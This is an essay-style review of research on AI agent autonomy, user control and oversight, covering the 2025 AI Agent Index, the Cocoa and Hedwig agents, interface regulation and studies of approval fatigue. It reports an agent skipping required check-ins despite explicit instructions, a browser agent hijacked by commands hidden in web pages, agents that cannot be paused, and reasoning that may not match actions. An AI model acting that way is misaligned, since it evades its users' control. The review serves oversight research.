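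Another criticism comes from *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026), which adapts the levels for regulated settings such as public administration and adds five levels of agency. These range from an agent that can only reason about the text it receives to one that can make changes that are hard to undo, such as submitting an official filing. Safin and Balta argue that developers cannot choose autonomy and agency independently in these settings, because an agent should be able to do less when people are less available to correct its mistakes.

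An agent that scans new legislation and posts summaries can therefore run with little supervision, because it cannot alter any official record. An agent that updates those records should wait for a person to start each step. This seems right, and it does not contradict the essay. Feng and colleagues claim that a developer *can* set autonomy and agency separately, while Safin and Balta consider which combinations are wise. Safin and Balta have not tested their account with data. Their version of L5 also lets the supervisor intervene, whereas Feng's observer can only watch or switch the agent off.

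### The 2025 AI Agent Index

Feng also helped apply the levels to existing products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), which documents 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Leon Staufer of the University of Cambridge led the work, and Feng was one of six equal contributors listed after Staufer.

The team started with 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to reach at least L2, make at least three tool calls by itself, be able to change things on a computer, and handle a range of loosely specified tasks. It also had to be publicly available and either popular or made by a major company. The team describes the L2 requirement as doing most tasks independently and relying on the user for critical decisions, which sounds closer to L3 or L4.

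Seven authors filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in total, and at least one other person checked every entry. They used public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, but did not run experiments on the agents. The team gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. The levels below are therefore judgements about how products appear to work, not results from assisted evaluations.

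| Type of agent | Number in the Index | Typical autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | L1–L3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | L4–L5 |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | L1–L2 during design, often L3–L5 in use |

Many products cover several levels. ChatGPT can answer a simple question at L1 and act on websites at L4 in the same chat window, and Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not realise when a request will have real consequences. An autonomy certificate that gave only a product's highest level would also provide little information about how the product usually behaves. Some business platforms, such as HubSpot, let customers decide whether their agents need approval, so the platform's developer does not fully control the agents' level.

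Users' control over these agents varies widely. Some coding agents ask before they edit files or run commands, and some browser agents ask only before risky steps such as payments. Five of the 30 agents give users little or no opportunity to step in during a task. Twenty have a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that can run autonomously do not. If those four really can't be paused or stopped, their users have less control than Feng's L5 observer, who has an off-switch.

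Information about safety was even harder to find. The team looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 agents and found nothing public in 135 of the 240 cases. It found no published internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four had a system card, a document about a system's risks and tests, that covered the agent itself and not just the model inside it. Some companies may have run tests without publishing the results, but outsiders cannot check.

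The gaps also affect Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, which operates at L4–L5, the highest autonomy in the Index. In 2025, security researchers found several ways to make Comet follow malicious commands hidden in web pages. Perplexity has published research on defending against such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself and no third-party testing.

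## Agents that share control with their users

After choosing an agent's level of autonomy, a developer still has to decide how the agent and its user should divide the work. Feng has helped build two agents that approach this differently. Cocoa, made for scientists, lets users divide up the steps of a task in advance and change the division later. Hedwig, made for programmers, learns when to stop and ask its user for approval or guidance.

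### Planning and working together in Cocoa

Feng, Pu and colleagues began *Cocoa* (2024) by asking nine doctoral students about the documents where they kept their project notes. The students wanted help finding and understanding papers, but they wanted to do most high-level reasoning themselves. One said that ideas came from tinkering with the reading, and another worried about losing a sense of ownership. The team therefore put an agent inside a document editor and let users assign each step of a plan to the agent or to themselves.

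The paper follows a fictional researcher, Nora, whose notes include a question about new ways for AI agents to gather human feedback. She highlights the question, and the agent reads the rest of her document and offers several plans. She picks a plan to list relevant topics, search for papers and look for connections between them, which she can edit like any bulleted list. She leaves the broad paper search to the agent because it takes a lot of effort and carries little risk, but she assigns herself the choice of a few papers to start from.

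Nora then runs the plan. The agent lists some topics and stops at her step, where she adds papers she already knows, including a few a collaborator recommended. The agent uses them to search more widely and shows the results as cards in a sidebar, where she deletes the irrelevant ones. She could also run one step at a time and fix a poor result before later steps relied on it.

The plan can change after work starts. When the agent finds an interesting author, Nora rewrites the next step to cover that author's papers, and the agent redoes the steps that follow. She later dislikes its summary of common themes, so she takes over that step and reads the papers herself. Feng and colleagues borrowed this approach from computational notebooks, in which data scientists run a program piece by piece and revise it as they see the results.

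Between October and December 2024, they compared Cocoa with a chat window beside the same document editor. Both used the same agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could search millions of papers. Sixteen researchers in or near computer science spent 25 minutes with each system, working on open questions from their own projects.

| Measure | Cocoa | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to steer (median, out of 5) | 4 | 3 |
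| Easy to use (median, out of 5) | 4 | 4.5 |
| General usefulness (median, out of 5) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Share of session spent just inspecting output | 33.6% | 54.1% |
| Share of session spent refining output or, in Cocoa, doing one's own steps | 15.2% | 3.1% |

No participant rated Cocoa harder to steer than the chat window. The differences in ease of use and usefulness were not statistically significant, although a study of 16 people could easily miss a modest difference. Participants gave the ratings themselves, and nobody independently judged whether their research was any better. Cocoa differed from the chat window in several ways at once, so the study can't show which feature helped. Feng and colleagues suggest testing versions with individual features removed.

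The lab study also gives little evidence about how people divide work with the agent, because most participants gave it every step. Some were curious about what it could do, and one said there was too little time to do any steps by hand. Seven of the 16 then used Cocoa for a week on real projects and kept more steps for themselves, such as developing arguments and running experiments. One had the agent find key papers, added material from interview notes, and then had the agent propose interventions based on both.

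This is better evidence that people want to divide the work, but it comes from seven volunteers with no comparison system. GPT-4o is also much weaker than current models. One participant kept the final step, which concerned the project's main innovation, because they distrusted the agent. A better model might change that, but it would not change the view of the student who got ideas from tinkering. Cocoa won a Best Paper Award at CHI 2026, placing it in the top 1% of submissions, as Pistorius (2026) reported in *HCDE researchers contribute new work at CHI 2026*.

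### Learning when to ask in Hedwig

Assigning every step would be tedious for a programmer who uses an agent all day. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 21 programmers, 20 of whom had at least eight years' experience. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs getting through review, and 12 worried about losing their understanding of the code. Even so, 11 wanted check-ins only at key milestones, and two more wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

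Tanjal Shukla led the work, and Feng was second author. Hedwig runs from the command line and uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. A developer can give it rules in plain language, which it sorts into hard constraints and behavioural guidance and shows to the developer for confirmation. "Never write to files under config/prod/" becomes a hard constraint, which ordinary software enforces regardless of what the model decides. A request to reuse existing code where possible becomes behavioural guidance, which Hedwig stores as text, along with the developer's past corrections, and adds to the model's prompt when a related task comes up.

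A separate classifier decides whether an action that breaks no hard constraint needs a check-in. It considers 13 features of the action, including the size of the change, whether it affects security, how confident the model is, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions. The method is logistic regression, which in its standard form turns the features into a score between 0 and 1:

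p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + Σ(wᵢ × xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the value of feature *i*, wᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. After each decision, wᵢ changes by η × (y − p) × xᵢ, where y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial, and η is a small number that sets how fast the weights change. A surprising decision therefore changes the weights more than an expected one.

In the team's demonstration, Hedwig carries out actions that score above 0.90 without comment. It also carries out those that score between 0.20 and 0.90, but lists them for the developer to inspect afterwards. It asks first only when an action scores below 0.20. That threshold looks lenient, because if the score estimates the chance of approval, Hedwig would go ahead with a change that had only a 25% chance of being approved.

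The model can also stop to ask for help when it is unsure. Safin and Balta call this kind of pause escalation, as distinct from a checkpoint, which always stops the work at a set point. They warn that overly frequent or vague escalation erodes trust. Hedwig explains each check-in, and its end-of-session summary counts check-ins triggered by its rules separately from those the model initiated. A developer can also withdraw trust from one area of the code without resetting everything else.

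Shukla and colleagues evaluated Hedwig with two invented personas, one cautious and one permissive, instead of real developers. They trained Hedwig on 20 artificial decisions from each persona, repeated three times, and gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, written instructions expressing the same preferences. Both agents then did two small programming tasks involving 11 write operations, and another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged which operations required a check-in.

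| Persona | Required check-ins | Hedwig | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | Caught 4, made 2 extra | Caught 2, made none extra |
| Permissive | 0 | Made 4 extra | Made none |

The two operations that Claude Code missed changed how other code calls a function, and it had explicit instructions to ask first. This is a good reason to enforce important rules outside the model, though the evidence comes from a single run. The count also excludes Claude Code's standard permission prompts, which appear regardless of the user's preferences. With those switched on, a developer could have stopped both changes.

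The results are weaker evidence of learning. Hedwig made six check-ins for the cautious persona and only two fewer for the permissive one. It keeps some checks even for trusted developers, so fixed rules may explain much of its perfect score.

In a smaller exercise with the personas, two weights also moved in the wrong direction. Shukla and colleagues write that raising a feature's weight pushes Hedwig towards automatic approval. But the weight on risky types of change rose by 0.24 for the cautious persona, which rejects such changes, and fell by 0.33 for the permissive one. They present this as personalisation, but either the paper describes the direction incorrectly or the classifier learned this feature backwards.

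### Regulating the interface

Developers can remove controls like these whenever they become inconvenient, so Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* that regulators require some of them. Precedents include laws that require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails. The button is useless unless the company can remove people from its list, and the team expects rules about agents' interfaces to force similar changes to the systems behind them.

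They studied 22 systems, including Cocoa, Claude Code and OpenAI's Operator. Each was interactive, worked in several steps, could use tools or take actions, and was either publicly documented or open to the public. Three of the authors read papers, watched demonstrations and tried the systems where possible. They collected screenshots of individual controls, grouped controls with similar functions, and identified six features that regulators could require.

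| Feature | What users could do | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Visible reasoning, plans and actions | Follow the agent's work step by step | The stated reasoning may not match what the model actually did |
| Transfer of control | Pause the agent or take over | Some actions may already be under way or complete |
| Watch mode | Supervise the agent directly on sensitive sites, such as a bank's | Users may not pay attention |
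| Custom rules | Decide when the agent needs approval | The agent may misread a vague rule |
| Editable memory | Correct or delete what the agent has inferred about them | Developers may bury the controls in menus |
| Sandbox status | See whether the agent is confined to an isolated environment and whether anything has leaked out | A poor measure may make a failing sandbox look healthy |

Feng and colleagues recommend starting with features that developers have little commercial reason to provide. Many agents already show their reasoning because users like it, but few show the condition of their sandbox. The sandbox is their most convincing example, because a company required to show its condition would first have to monitor it. They also want independent evaluators to check that the features work.

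The proposal cannot cover every agent. In Feng's essay on autonomy, an agent's user may be another agent, in which case there may be no screen to regulate. The team also drew its list of features from existing products and did not test whether any feature makes people safer. It recommends such tests, citing experience with regulating "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they did not intend.

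### The cost of asking

Every check-in takes time, and the careless approval that Mitchell and colleagues warned about could undermine all three projects. The evidence on time alone is fairly favourable. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a method for timing check-ins that weighs the time they take against the expected time needed to find and redo mistakes. In a test with 48 people supervising simulated agents, tasks took 13.54% less time than when people checked only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate check-ins.

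Check-ins helped most when an error came early in a task, cutting the time taken by about 29%. They cut it by about 2% when the error came in the middle and added 4.5% when it came late. Six of each participant's seven tasks contained an error, which favours check-ins. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without error about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to about 90%, and most check-ins would find nothing wrong. Zhou and colleagues accept that as agents improve, check-ins will matter less for catching errors and more for keeping users' trust at the right level.

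Finding errors is also hard for people who are paying attention. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used an agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

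The team then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. People found errors faster with it (in about 230 seconds instead of 271), but their overall accuracy barely changed (77% against 73%). When they missed an error, they were also more confident in their answer (4.8 out of 7 against 3.6). Participants in the second study often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. The studies were small, but they suggest that Cocoa, and any rule requiring visible plans, could lead people to trust bad work because the plan looks sensible.

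The evidence on users approving prompts automatically is more worrying. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so this figure alone does not prove carelessness. In a test with dangerous commands, however, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053, according to the website Hyrax's account of Anthropic's figures. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. Anthropic used these results to justify making automatic checking the default on several plans.

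Some people stop reviewing what an agent does altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and links 80 of them to users who had turned on automatic approval, some to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Thirty-one reports, including some of those 80, involved prompts that showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. Automatic approval does not always mean inattention. Usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) show that experienced Claude Code users turn it on more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

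Feng and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in the Cocoa paper. They argue that asking for approval at every new step can reduce supervision to rubber-stamping, whereas a plan written in advance lets users spot risky steps and do those steps themselves. A user can't complete such a step by clicking "approve". Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which Hyrax also reported, offers some support. Users may reject a plan just to revise it, but the figure at least suggests that they read plans more carefully than individual prompts.

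Hedwig checks in less often as a developer's approvals accumulate. Shukla and colleagues argue that a missed check-in is worse than an unnecessary one, which takes about two seconds. They ignore the effect each unnecessary request has on how carefully people read the next. Hedwig also treats an approval rate of 90% as a sign that a developer wants fewer check-ins, and Claude Code's users as a whole already exceed that rate. It could therefore reduce check-ins when a developer is approving requests out of fatigue rather than trust and has stopped paying attention.

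Hedwig records how carefully developers review changes, which might help it tell the two apart, but nobody has tested this. Shukla and colleagues plan a lab study of how much check-ins burden developers and whether developers trust the agent the right amount. Planting a few bad changes among the good ones, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for agents in general, would show whether developers' approvals are reliable enough for Hedwig to learn from.
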